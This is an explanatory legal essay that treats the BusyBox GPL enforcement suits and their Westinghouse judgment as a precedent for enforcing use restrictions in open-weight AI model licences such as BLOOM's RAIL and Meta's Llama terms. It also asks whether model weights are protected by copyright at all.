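# The BusyBox copyright suits as a precedent for enforcing use restrictions on released AI model weights

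## What is a BusyBox suit, and what is a use-restriction licence on model weights?

The BusyBox suits are copyright cases that two developers of BusyBox, a small free program found in routers and televisions, pursued in United States courts between 2007 and 2011. The program's licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), required the defendants to give customers its source code, but they had shipped it in their products without doing so. More recently, some AI developers who publish a trained model's weights for anyone to download have attached use-restriction licences, which forbid certain purposes, such as weapons work or surveillance. Some policymakers count on these terms to limit misuse. In both cases, a private party gives something away, claims copyright in it, and relies on a licence to control what others do with it.

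Copyright gives the owner of a work exclusive rights, chiefly to copy it, adapt it and distribute copies. A copyright licence is permission to do one of these things, and the owner may attach terms to it. If a novelist licenses a publisher to print 5,000 paperbacks and the publisher prints 8,000, it has no permission for the last 3,000, and the novelist can sue over them. Copyright does not reserve reading to the author, so a novelist who wanted to stop soldiers from reading the book would need another legal ground. A public licence works like the publisher's, except that the owner grants it to everyone at once by putting its text alongside the work.

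In September 2007 the Software Freedom Law Center, a non-profit that gives free legal help to open source projects, filed the first BusyBox suit on behalf of the program's developers. The defendant was Monsoon Multimedia, a maker of video streaming devices. *Open Source Software Authors Launch Legal Enforcement Campaign* (2008), by the law firm Goodwin, describes the charge that Monsoon distributed devices containing BusyBox without making the source code available to their users. Nobody accused Monsoon of using BusyBox for a bad purpose. Within three months the Center had brought the same complaint against two makers of wireless networking gear and against Verizon, over its routers. Nearly all the BusyBox cases ended with the defendant releasing code and paying money.

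### BusyBox and version 2 of the GPL

A router is a small computer that needs basic commands to list files, copy them, start programs and obtain a network address. On a desktop Linux machine, each command is usually a separate program. BusyBox, according to its website, combines "tiny versions of many common UNIX utilities into a single small executable". Its developers wrote it for machines with little memory. Many device makers ship it because they can leave out the commands they do not need, add a Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and a few configuration files, and have a working system for free.

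They ship a binary. Programmers write source code, which people can read and edit, and a compiler translates it into binary instructions that a processor carries out. Someone who has only the binary can run the program but will find it very hard to repair or change. The GPL exists to ensure that people who receive the binary can also get the source code. BusyBox's developers release current versions under version 2 only, published by the Free Software Foundation as *GNU General Public License v2.0 only* (1991).

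Suppose a company sells routers built on circuit boards from a supplier, and the software on those boards already includes BusyBox.

A company has no obligations under the BusyBox licence while its engineers only run the program. Section 0 limits the licence to copying, distribution and modification, and adds that "the act of running the Program is not restricted". The company can therefore run BusyBox for any purpose, including in a hospital or a missile factory.

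The first sale changes its position, because the buyer receives a copy of the binary inside the router. Under section 3 a distributor of binaries has three ways to comply:

- It can put the complete source code in the box.
- It can include a written offer, good for at least three years, to supply the source to anyone for no more than the cost of sending it.
- It can pass along an offer that it received from someone else, but only if the distribution is noncommercial, which rules this out for a company selling routers.

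The licence defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", and for a binary this includes the scripts that control compilation and installation. A company that supplies files from which nobody could rebuild the program has therefore not complied. The duty to provide source code applies even if the company did not modify the program, and the company cannot meet it by referring customers to its supplier. According to BusyBox's licensing page, a company that redistributes a vendor's software is itself copying and distributing GPL code, so it must comply even if the vendor has already done so.

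If the engineers altered BusyBox, section 2 requires them to mark the changed files and, if they distribute the result, to license the whole modified program to everyone, free of charge, under the GPL. Lawyers and programmers call this copyleft. Anyone may share the program, as long as recipients get the source and the same rights. The licence does not cover independent programs that are merely stored alongside BusyBox.

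Suppose the company ships the routers without the source code or an offer to supply it. Under section 4, an attempt to copy or distribute outside the licence "will automatically terminate your rights under this License". The company then has no permission to make copies, and on the licence's wording, each further router it ships infringes copyright. Customers who bought the routers keep their own rights as long as they comply with the licence.

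Two more sections matter in a dispute. Under section 5, nobody has to accept the GPL, since nobody signed it, but nothing else gives permission to modify or distribute the program. A defendant therefore gains little by arguing that it never agreed to the terms, because without them it had no right to distribute copies. Section 6 gives every recipient a licence directly from the original licensor, however many suppliers stand in between. BusyBox's authors could therefore deal directly with a television maker they had never met. Section 6 also bars anyone who redistributes the program from imposing "any further restrictions" on the rights the GPL grants, so a reseller cannot, for example, let customers copy BusyBox only if they stay out of the arms trade.

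### What model weights are

Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, defines weights as "the numerical settings a model learns during training that shape how it responds". These numbers are close to random at the start of training. A training program gives the model a very large amount of text or images, measures the error in its predictions, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce that error slightly. The result is a set of files containing the numbers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time.

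The GPL distinguishes between source code and compiled programs, and weights resemble neither. No programmer typed them, and a person reading them learns almost nothing, unlike with source code. A processor also cannot run them as instructions, as it would a compiled program; separate software has to load the numbers and do arithmetic with them. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation said in an interview for TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that a weights file looks like "a stream of data with a bunch of commas in it", and he doubts that it contains a copyrightable work.

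The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making modifications, a definition that fits models awkwardly. People who adapt a model usually fine-tune it, training the existing weights a little further on new examples. For them the preferred form is arguably the weights, which they already have. Someone rebuilding the model from nothing would need the training data and the training code. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that there are strong arguments for treating training data as the counterpart of source code. But developers often cannot share that data, as Dolan noted in the same article. Under a BusyBox-style bargain the distributor hands over the source, and there is no agreement on what the equivalent would be for a model.

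### Licences that restrict use

Many developers release weights under ordinary software licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which put no limits on use. Others have chosen licences that restrict what people may do with the model. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, trace the proposal for such licences to 2018. They argue that without them developers must either release a model with no restrictions or not release it, and that legislation moves too slowly to fill the gap. They also expect the terms to deter misuse without much litigation, since corporate legal departments check the agreements their companies sign. That is plausible for a bank but much less so for an anonymous fraudster.

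The best-known early use-restriction licence covers BLOOM, a large language model from BigScience, an open research collaboration. The Responsible AI License, or RAIL, is dated 19 May 2022 (BigScience, 2022). It covers the "learnt weights" and treats the accompanying source code as separate material, to which the use restrictions do not apply. Anyone may copy, adapt and share the model free of charge, but paragraph 5 forbids the uses listed in an attachment with 13 entries. Some entries are very broad, such as the ban on any use that breaks any applicable law. Others are narrow, such as the bans on giving medical advice, predicting that a person will commit a crime, and publishing text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. None of the 13 entries covers weapons or warfare. According to BigScience's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the community restricted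 uses for which it thought the model technically unfit, along with uses that concerned it on ethical or legal grounds.

Under paragraph 4, anyone who distributes BLOOM must include the use restrictions in the next agreement as "an enforceable provision". The definition of distribution covers a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, and the definition of a derivative includes a new model trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly. The licence borrows copyleft's method of passing terms on to each recipient, but it bans certain uses instead of requiring source code. In paragraph 7, the licensor also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", though it is hard to see how it could do this once the files are on someone else's hard drive.

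BigScience later generalised the text for other models, with almost no changes, as the BigScience Open RAIL-M License, where the M stands for "model". *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, from BigCode, a sister project on code-writing models, explains that "open" in OpenRAIL means that access and reuse are royalty-free and that people may redistribute under any agreement that includes the use restrictions. Wording differs between licences in the family in ways that could matter in court. The BLOOM licence grants its copyright permission subject to its terms but calls that permission "irrevocable" and has no counterpart to the GPL's automatic termination. BigCode's later agreement makes compliance with the restrictions "a condition to the grants".

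Meta wrote its own terms for Llama, the family of models it launched in February 2023. The main text of the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* bans few uses, but it requires users to follow a separate acceptable use policy, which is "hereby incorporated by reference" and so forms part of the licence. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers the subjects that BigScience left out. It bans "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", as well as creating malware and deliberately removing safety measures. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users when Meta released the model must request a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Some terms apply to sharing, including a duty to keep an attribution notice in every copy, and these look much like ordinary software terms. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same structure and user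 threshold.

Other developers have drafted their own terms. Cooley's guide lists limits on commercial use, caps on volume, branding requirements and bans on using a model to build a competitor. Fontana complains in the TechTarget article that the use restrictions in such custom licences may be well meant but "are difficult to interpret". Under the BLOOM attachment, for example, a hospital that used the model to put a patient leaflet into plainer language would have to guess whether it was providing medical advice.

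### Which models carry which terms in late 2026

Permissive licences, chiefly MIT and Apache 2.0, require little beyond keeping the copyright notices and do not list forbidden purposes. Several of the most prominent developers now use them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, attached use restrictions to its early releases but has since moved to MIT, according to TechTarget. In May 2026, the engineering blog tianpan.co listed DeepSeek V4, recent text models in Alibaba's Qwen family, Mistral Small and OpenAI's gpt-oss as permissive. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. The chipmaker Nvidia replaced its custom licence terms with OpenMDW, a permissive licence that the Linux Foundation designed for models and revised in May 2026. OpenMDW grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together, so recipients need not work out which of them applies to model weights.

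Meta has partly moved toward permissive licences. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, according to *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) by Hugging Face, which runs the main website for downloading models. The far larger Muse Spark Open followed in October. The headline of Chen (2026), *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, is reason enough not to count it as permissive. The older Llama models remain available, and under Meta's guidance for developers, fine-tuning them is still subject to the community licence and the use policy.

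Use restrictions have therefore become less common among leading developers but have not disappeared. The analyst Stephen O'Grady surveyed 68 models in May 2026, and TechTarget reports his results using categories that the G7 digital ministers published in June. Of the 40 models that were not closed, half counted as "open weights" and half as only "weights available", a category that may include models with use restrictions. The survey counts obscure and popular models equally, so it only roughly indicates how much actual use falls under restrictive terms.

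Use restrictions would affect only some AI models, even if courts enforced them fully. A developer who releases weights under MIT or Apache 2.0 has no use restriction to enforce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models private (Fortune, 2026), so they can cut off a customer without going to court. Use-restriction licences matter for the models in between, whose developers have given up physical control of the weights but hope to keep some legal control.

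### Sharing and use

If the missile factory runs BusyBox on its own machines, it complies with the GPL, and it would still comply if it sold those machines with the source code included. If it uses Llama 4 to help design a warhead, it breaks Meta's policy even if it never gives anyone a copy of the model. The GPL puts conditions on sharing the software but not on using it, while the licences on BLOOM and Llama let people share the models but restrict what they may do with them, even in private.

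BusyBox's authors sued companies for copyright infringement and got them to comply with licence terms on distributing copies. Can the developer of an open-weight model, or another private party, enforce terms on how people use copies they already have in the same way?

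## What did the BusyBox plaintiffs obtain, and what did the court decide?

Two of BusyBox's principal developers, Erik Andersen and Rob Landley, sued seven companies one after another in 2007 and 2008. In December 2009, Andersen and the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that manages money and legal matters for free software projects, sued fourteen more in a single case. The plaintiffs filed the cases in the federal trial court in Manhattan, and none reached a trial. Judges entered judgment against two defendants, Bell Microproducts and Westinghouse Digital Electronics, because neither was defending itself.

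| Defendant | Filed | Outcome | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monsoon Multimedia | 19 September 2007 | Settlement, October 2007 | Source code, compliance officer, notice to past recipients, payment, rights restored |
| Xterasys | November 2007 | Settlement, December 2007 | As Monsoon, plus a halt to distribution until the plaintiffs' lawyers had checked the source |
| High-Gain Antennas | November 2007 | Settlement, March 2008 | Promise to conform to the GPL |
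| Verizon | 6 December 2007 | Settlement, March 2008 | As Monsoon, but the supplier, Actiontec, took on the duties and paid |
| Bell Microproducts | 9 June 2008 | Default judgment, September 2008; Bell moved to set it aside | Surrender of products, under the judgment |
| Super Micro Computer | 9 June 2008 | Settlement | Source code, compliance officer, notice, payment |
| Extreme Networks | 17 July 2008 | Settlement, October 2008 | None announced |
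| GCI, Comtrend, Samsung, Dobbs-Stanford | 14 December 2009 | Settlements, March to May 2010 | None in the dismissals |
| Humax, Astak, Bosch, JVC, Versa | 14 December 2009 | Dismissals, June 2010 to January 2011 | None in the dismissals |
| Westinghouse Digital Electronics | 14 December 2009 | Default judgment, 27 July 2010 | $90,000 in damages, $47,685 in fees and costs, injunction, surrender of televisions |
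| Western Digital, ZyXEL | 14 December 2009 | Dismissals, May and November 2011 | None in the dismissals |
| Best Buy | 14 December 2009 | Dismissal with prejudice, June 2011 | None in the dismissal |
| Phoebe Micro | 14 December 2009 | Dismissal, September 2012 | None in the dismissal |

### The Monsoon terms

The plaintiffs' main leverage was that Monsoon needed their permission to keep distributing BusyBox. They read the GPL to mean that Monsoon's breach had terminated its licence and that only the developers could restore it, even if Monsoon published the source code late. Forty-one days after filing suit, they agreed to restore the licence on terms set out in the Software Freedom Law Center's *BusyBox Developers and Monsoon Multimedia Agree to Dismiss GPL Lawsuit* (2007).

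Monsoon promised to publish the source code for the version of BusyBox it had distributed, which was only late compliance with the licence. It also promised "substantial efforts" to tell people who already had the software about their rights. Those customers had bought a television streaming device without learning that they could ask for the code, so publishing it on a website would have done little for anyone who never looked there.

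Two other terms went beyond anything in the GPL. Monsoon had to appoint an Open Source Compliance Officer to oversee its future releases, and it paid the plaintiffs an undisclosed sum. *In a Win For GPL, Open Source Group Settles* (InternetNews, 2007) reports that Daniel Ravicher, the Center's legal director, said the Center sought "a fair amount of financial compensation" and had no hard formula for it. Without figures, outsiders cannot tell whether defendants paid to compensate for harm, to cover legal fees or to end the suits quickly.

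A defendant willing to spend more on lawyers could have disputed that it needed the plaintiffs to restore its licence. It might have argued that it regained its rights by downloading BusyBox again, since every new copy comes with a licence from the original licensor. Andersen and Landley could also give permission only for the code they owned, and BusyBox had many other contributors. The case settled before a judge considered either point.

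### The other suits of 2007 and 2008

Ravicher told InternetNews that third parties had warned Xterasys, which made networking equipment, in July 2006 and that the Center had written to it directly in May 2007. The company settled within a month of being sued. *BusyBox Developers and Xterasys Corporation Agree to Settle GPL Lawsuit* (2007), by the Software Freedom Law Center, lists the Monsoon terms and a stricter one, that Xterasys would stop distributing BusyBox binaries until the Center confirmed that the complete source code was on the company's website. Many Xterasys products contained BusyBox, so in practice the plaintiffs' lawyers decided when the company could ship them again.

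eWeek's *SFLC to Dismiss GPL Lawsuit* (2008) reports that High-Gain Antennas, sued on the same day, also had not answered the developers' request for source code. It too promised to comply after it was sued.

Verizon was a much larger defendant. Actiontec Electronics had made the routers that Verizon gave its internet customers, but the GPL still applied to Verizon. According to the Software Freedom Law Center's *BusyBox Developers Agree To End GPL Lawsuit Against Verizon* (2008), Actiontec agreed in the settlement to appoint a compliance officer, publish the source code, notify past recipients and pay the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs restored both companies' rights to distribute BusyBox under the GPL. By suing Verizon, they had reached its supplier, which was better placed to produce the source code.

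The Software Freedom Law Center announced two more suits in *SFLC Files Another Round of GPL Violation Lawsuits* (2008). Super Micro Computer settled on much the same terms as Monsoon, according to the Center. Extreme Networks, sued a month after those two suits, settled in under three months, but *BusyBox Developers Settle Case With Extreme Networks* (2008) does not give the terms.

Bell Microproducts, which traded as Hammer Storage, missed its deadline after two extensions. Judge Harold Baer signed a default judgment on 10 September 2008 and asked a magistrate judge to work out the remedy, according to docket entries that Alexander Terekhov, a critic of the suits, posted in *The Busybox/softwarefreedom.org 'won' in court (default judgment)* (2008). Rjack (2008), another critic on the same mailing list, quoted an order for Bell to deliver up "all products, including the MyShare HN1200" that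 incorporated the plaintiffs' work. Two weeks later Bell's lawyers moved to set the judgment aside, as Terekhov reported in a follow-up. His copy of the docket ends with that motion and doesn't show whether the judgment stood, so the case is best not counted as a win.

### The suit against fourteen companies

The 2009 complaint covered nearly 20 products, including televisions and Blu-ray players. Aaron Williamson, a lawyer at the Software Freedom Law Center, called the suit a last resort against companies that had ignored requests for source code or had not meaningfully responded (*Best Buy, Samsung, Westinghouse, And Eleven Other Brands Named In SFLC Lawsuit*, 2009). The plaintiffs asked for an injunction, damages, the defendants' profits and their own legal expenses.

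Judge Shira Scheindlin sent the parties to settlement talks in February 2010, and the lawyers estimated that a trial would take fifteen days. Humax told the court that it needed more time to investigate "complex issues regarding software code" and that having its parent company in Korea slowed the investigation, according to the docket of *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. v. Best Buy Co., Inc. et al* in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. A company that sells devices under its own brand may have to trace the software back through its parent or suppliers before it can hand over any source code.

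By June 2010 GCI, Comtrend, Samsung and Dobbs-Stanford had settled, according to the Software Freedom Law Center's *Motion Against Westinghouse Digital Electronics in GPL Compliance Lawsuit* (2010). Other defendants settled over the next two years. Most of the dismissals were without prejudice, which left the plaintiffs free to sue the same company again. They contain no promise of source code or payment, though a private agreement could have contained both. The Software Freedom Conservancy wrote on an earlier version of its litigation page that it never settles unless it believes full compliance has been achieved or soon will be.

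Compliance was therefore probably common among the fourteen defendants, but the evidence for it comes mostly from the plaintiffs' own statements. Releasing code, appointing an officer and paying are documented for only four settlements (Monsoon, Xterasys, Actiontec and Super Micro), although nearly all BusyBox defendants are commonly said to have done all three.

### The Westinghouse judgment

Westinghouse Digital Electronics sold high-definition televisions and offered their software for download on its website. Ravicher wrote to its chief executive on 2 September 2009, and a company lawyer replied on 15 September. The company answered the complaint the following March, then stopped responding. It had made an assignment for the benefit of creditors, a Californian alternative to bankruptcy in which a company hands its assets to someone who sells them to pay its debts.

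In June 2010 the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment as a sanction for Westinghouse's failure to take part, or alternatively for summary judgment, a ruling on the merits without a trial. They set out their legal argument in the Software Freedom Law Center's *Notice of Plaintiffs' Motion for Default, or in the Alternative, Summary Judgment* (2010). Westinghouse had supplied neither source code nor an offer of it. Before downloading the software, people also had to accept Westinghouse's own licence, which allowed use for "personal, non-commercial purposes only". Because the GPL bars added restrictions, the plaintiffs listed this limit as a separate violation.

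The plaintiffs in the best-known BusyBox ruling challenged a use restriction. A company that added BLOOM's list of forbidden uses to its copies of BusyBox could have faced the same complaint.

Scheindlin (2010), in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. v. Best Buy Co., Inc. et al*, granted the default judgment on 27 July and did not go on to address the motion for summary judgment. She found that Westinghouse infringed by distributing BusyBox "in a manner that did not comply with the License", as quoted in Out-Law News' *US court backs open source licence over TV maker's restrictions*. She also found the infringement wilful, because Westinghouse had continued after being told of it.

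She awarded statutory damages, which a copyright owner can claim without proving any loss. This matters a great deal when the developers give their program away. Section 504(c) of the US Copyright Act generally allows between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, however many copies the defendant made. In a music file-sharing case that the lawyer Andrew Berger discusses, a jury awarded $675,000 for 30 songs, or $22,500 each. BusyBox was one work, so the maximum Westinghouse faced did not depend on how many televisions it had sold.

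The plaintiffs asked for the maximum of $150,000. Judge Scheindlin set the damages at $30,000 and tripled them to $90,000 because the infringement was wilful. The Copyright Act has no rule that damages be tripled, and she could have chosen another figure within the statutory range.

She then ordered Westinghouse to pay $47,685 in legal fees and costs for a motion that nobody had opposed. According to the District Court's docket, Ravicher had worked 54.2 hours at $550 an hour and two colleagues 43 hours at $400, which comes to $47,010, and experts cost another $675. LWN (2010), a Linux news site, swapped two digits and gave the total as $47,865.

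The order also permanently barred Westinghouse from distributing anything containing BusyBox and required it to hand over every television it held that contained the program. The plaintiffs planned to give these to charity. In *Conservancy Receives Default Judgment For BusyBox GPL Enforcement* (2010), the Software Freedom Conservancy called this the first US injunction ordering a GPL violator to stop non-compliant distribution for good. An order to stop distribution does not produce source code, however, and Bradley Kuhn, the Conservancy's president, explained in *More GPL Enforcement Progress* (2010) that the primary goal was to get source code to everyone who had received the binaries. He added that an injunction mattered when a company would not cooperate.

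It was unclear whether the plaintiffs could collect the money. Two weeks earlier, a federal judge had ordered Westinghouse to pay Zenith more than $75 million for patent infringement (Zeveloff, 2010, *Zenith Awarded $75M In HDTV Patent Suit*). LWN told its readers not to expect the televisions soon, though it expected the other defendants to take notice.

### The successor company

In April 2010 a new company, Westinghouse Digital LLC, bought the assets it needed to continue the business. It kept the trade name, the web address, the president and many of the staff, and it went on posting software that contained BusyBox. The plaintiffs tried to add the new company as a defendant, but Scheindlin refused in April 2011. They also asked her to hold it in contempt of the injunction against its predecessor.

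An injunction normally binds only the parties and people acting with them. In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. v. Best Buy Co., Inc. et al* (Scheindlin, 2011), decided on 8 August 2011, the court held that it can also bind a successor if there is "substantial continuity of identity" between the two businesses. The new company had bought the assets before the injunction existed, but the court held that it could still be bound because it had known about the lawsuit.

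Unusually, Westinghouse Digital offered defences. It pointed to a 2008 settlement with the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, that required the old company to keep "appropriate firmware" on its website for five years. Scheindlin replied that nothing in the settlement required the firmware to contain BusyBox. The company also claimed fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, arguing that the posted software could not affect the market for BusyBox because humans could not read it and it worked on only one model of television. Scheindlin wrote that, by that logic, any use would be fair unless it led someone else to make unauthorised copies. The company did not argue that BusyBox was ineligible for copyright protection.

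She ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees and surrender infringing articles, and asked for evidence of its ability to pay and of the plaintiffs' lost profits. This time the plaintiffs had not chosen statutory damages, and lost profits are hard to prove for a program that its authors distribute for free.

None of this still stands, because Scheindlin vacated her own order on 5 January 2012, after Westinghouse Digital had appealed in September, and told the clerk to withdraw it from the docket. The docket entry includes no reason, but the appeal was withdrawn that March, which suggests a settlement. Anyone who knows the contempt ruling from Courthouse News, which reported it the week it came out, could easily mistake it for good law.

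### Best Buy's defence and the ownership of BusyBox

Best Buy, the electronics retailer, sold Blu-ray players under its Insignia brand. It filed a counterclaim in March 2010 and put up the fullest defence of any BusyBox defendant. In January 2011 the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have stopped the alleged infringement before trial. Long passages of Best Buy's reply survive in mailing-list posts by RJack (2011), who was openly hostile to the plaintiffs.

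Best Buy argued that the plaintiffs would not have waited almost 14 months to ask the court for help if they faced irreparable harm. It also accused them of making demands that went well beyond BusyBox. According to Best Buy, they demanded the right to approve the source code for future player software before its release, and pressed the chipmaker Broadcom to publish a proprietary file, arguing that it derived from the Linux kernel, in which the Conservancy held no rights. Best Buy said that on the same day, they praised the BusyBox build instructions as among the best they had seen in years.

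These are an opponent's allegations, but they fit the Conservancy's stated policy of settling only when a company complied with all the copyleft licences on its product. Supporters of the GPL could reasonably see full compliance as the point of enforcement. The policy also meant that the owner of part of one small program was bargaining over the rest of the device.

The brief's most dangerous argument concerned ownership. Only the owner of a copyright can sue for infringement. The Conservancy was acting as Andersen's enforcement agent, and Landley was not a plaintiff this time, so the case depended on Andersen's rights. Andersen had contributed code since 1999, and in October 2008 he registered his copyright in the "new and revised" code he had written for version 0.60.3, which dated from April 2002. Registration within five years of publication counts as evidence that a copyright is valid.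 Andersen registered after more than six years, so the judge could decide how much weight to give the registration.

Best Buy raised two objections, quoted in another post by RJack. Andersen had admitted that 25 other people contributed to version 0.60.3, and the registration named none of them. Best Buy argued that the registration therefore covered only what Andersen had written himself. It also claimed that some of his earlier code belonged to his former employer, Lineo, citing an email in which Andersen described putting copyright notices on BusyBox code for the company.

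The first objection would have narrowed the case without ending it, since a contributor can still sue over his own code. The Lineo claim was more serious. Westinghouse, for example, had distributed version 0.60.2, which Andersen had not registered. His lawyers had told the court that his registration of a later version was sufficient because he owned the code in both. If Lineo owned the older code, that argument failed. Best Buy accused the plaintiffs of winning the default judgment through a misstatement.

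Scheindlin never ruled on any of this. In June 2011 the plaintiffs dismissed their claim against Best Buy "with prejudice", so they could not bring it again. They withdrew the injunction motion a month later. In 2012 they again moved for summary judgment against Phoebe Micro, the last defendant. The parties agreed to dismiss the case on 21 September, the day Phoebe's response was due.

Ownership would be simpler for many models, because a company that trains a model with its own staff does not have 25 outside contributors whose rights a defendant can cite. A collaboration such as BigScience might have the same problem as BusyBox.

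### What the record is worth as precedent

A lawyer would find little in these cases to cite against a new defendant. A settlement is a contract that binds only the companies that signed it, and it does not show how a judge would have ruled. Because the sums are secret, the next defendant cannot use them to estimate the cost of settling either.

Nobody argued Westinghouse's side before the court entered judgment against it. Section 412 of the Copyright Act generally rules out statutory damages and legal fees when the infringement began before the owner registered the work. Andersen registered in October 2008, so a lawyer still working for Westinghouse would surely have checked whether the company first shipped BusyBox before then. An earlier date could have removed almost the entire award. Even a contested ruling would have had limited weight as precedent, because a federal district court's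 decision does not bind other courts or even other judges of the same court, though they may follow it if they find it persuasive.

The court did not decide the summary judgment motions of 2010 and 2012 or the injunction motion against Best Buy, which were its three chances to examine the plaintiffs' case more closely. Open source lawyers who need an appellate authority cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), which concerned model-railway software under a different licence. The Conservancy later sued the television maker Vizio for breach of contract rather than copyright infringement.

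Lawyers still took notice of the Westinghouse ruling. Within weeks, the law firm Finnegan had published Westermeier (2010), *Using Copyright Infringement Claims Against Violations of Open Source Licenses*, which analyzed the ruling's lessons for developers and users. An uncontested judgment can change the advice a company's lawyers give, even if it would not persuade an appeals court.

The suits are much better evidence about bargaining. By late 2009 the Center had handled more than a hundred compliance matters for its clients, and it reported that the vast majority ended with voluntary compliance. This gives some support to the view of McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues that licence terms can work without much litigation. But these companies had heard from a law firm that was known to sue, and those it sued had mostly ignored its letters. Xterasys did nothing for over a year after the first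 warning, then settled within a month of being sued. Companies might not comply voluntarily with a licence that nobody is prepared to enforce.

Large companies probably had stronger reasons to settle than statutory damages, which were capped at $150,000, a small sum for Samsung or Verizon. An injunction could stop them from selling a product, the claim for profits had no fixed limit, and fifteen days of trial would have been expensive for everyone. Monsoon's chairman, Graham Radstone, said that "settlement is far better than costly litigation".

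These defendants were also easy to pressure because they sold branded goods in American shops and could be served with a complaint at a known address. Westinghouse was the exception. It had no money and nobody left to defend it, and the plaintiffs won more against it on paper than against any other defendant.

Above all, a router maker could settle by publishing the BusyBox source, appointing an officer and paying, and then go on selling the same router. If Meta told a defence contractor to stop using Llama 4 for targeting, the contractor would have to abandon the product or rebuild it on another model, so it would have far more reason than Monsoon did to let a judge decide.

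## Are model weights protected by copyright?

BusyBox's developers never had to persuade a judge that copyright protects computer programs. Best Buy disputed who owned particular lines of the code and Westinghouse Digital claimed fair use, but neither is known to have argued that the code fell outside copyright altogether. Programmers had written the code, and US law treats programs as literary works. *AI Prompts*, a paper from the trademark owners' association INTA, quotes the Copyright Act's definition of literary works as those expressed in "words, numbers, or other verbal or numerical symbols". Model weights are also numbers, but a training process produces them rather than a programmer.

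*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) says there is no settled precedent on whether copyright covers model weights and considers protection unlikely.

A BusyBox defendant gained little by rejecting the GPL, because without the licence it had no right to distribute copies. If copyright does not cover the weights of Llama 4, someone who rejects Meta's licence could get the files from a third party and copy them without Meta's permission. Meta might still have a claim for breach of contract, but only against people who had agreed to a contract.

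### Registration before suit

Under section 411(a) of the Copyright Act, the owner of a US work must register it before suing for infringement. The Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that the owner must wait for the Copyright Office to act on the application. Registering a program is usually routine. The applicant names the author, pays a fee and deposits part of the source code. Erik Andersen had registered his work on one version of BusyBox more than a year before the 2009 suit.

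A developer applying to register copyright in model weights would have difficulty naming an author. The U.S. Copyright Office does not register anything produced by "a machine or mere mechanical process that operates randomly or automatically" without creative input from a person, and in March 2023 it issued guidance on how this rule applies to AI-generated material. Applicants must disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim. The Office registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with AI-generated pictures, as a compilation but denied protection to the individual images. A developer would likewise have to explain which part of the weights a person had created.

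It is not publicly known whether any developer has registered the weights of a large model. A developer could try to register them under the Copyright Office's "rule of doubt". Under this rule, a software company that wants to keep its source code secret can deposit the compiled program instead, and the Office registers it without deciding whether it qualifies for copyright. Registration would allow the developer to sue, but the certificate would give a judge little reason to think the weights were protected.

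If the Copyright Office refuses registration, the developer can still sue, provided it notifies the head of the Office, who may join the case to argue against registration. The requirement to apply for registration before suing covers only US works, so a developer that first published its weights abroad, as a Chinese or French company might, could often sue without applying.

A developer would still need to register early to get much money, because late registration generally rules out statutory damages and legal fees, which made up almost all of the Westinghouse award. The law allows a grace period of three months after first publication, but a developer that registers only after finding a violation will probably have missed it.

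### The case against protection

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, conclude in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that weights are "likely to be unprotectable in most cases". Their main argument is about authorship. Developers have a lot of influence over how a model behaves, but they do not choose the individual weights. For example, a team that wants a model to argue for a particular political view can gather texts expressing that view and train the model until its answers lean that way, without deciding the value of any weight.

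The Copyright Office asks whether a person exercised "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. It has applied this test to people who type prompts into image generators, comparing them to customers who tell a commissioned artist what to paint. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training at least as well, since the developer gives general instructions and an automatic process does the rest. In January 2025 the Office published a longer report on AI-generated material, which, according to Mathur's *Recent Developments in AI, Art & Copyright* (2025), reaffirmed that copyright requires a human author.

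Courts have backed the Office on this rule. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture, naming his "Creativity Machine" as its author. His application, quoted in CALI's casebook chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, described the picture as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine". The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in 2025, holding that works created entirely by autonomous AI systems are ineligible for copyright, as Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* explains. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. That leaves the ruling in place, but Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) points out that the Court could still take up human authorship in a later case.

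*Thaler* is less of an obstacle for model developers than it looks, because it leaves open whether a person who builds and uses a machine can claim authorship of its output. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no human contributed to the picture. On appeal he argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the judges refused to consider this because he had not preserved the argument. A developer claiming copyright in weights would argue much the same, that its staff built and ran the training program and therefore authored the weights.

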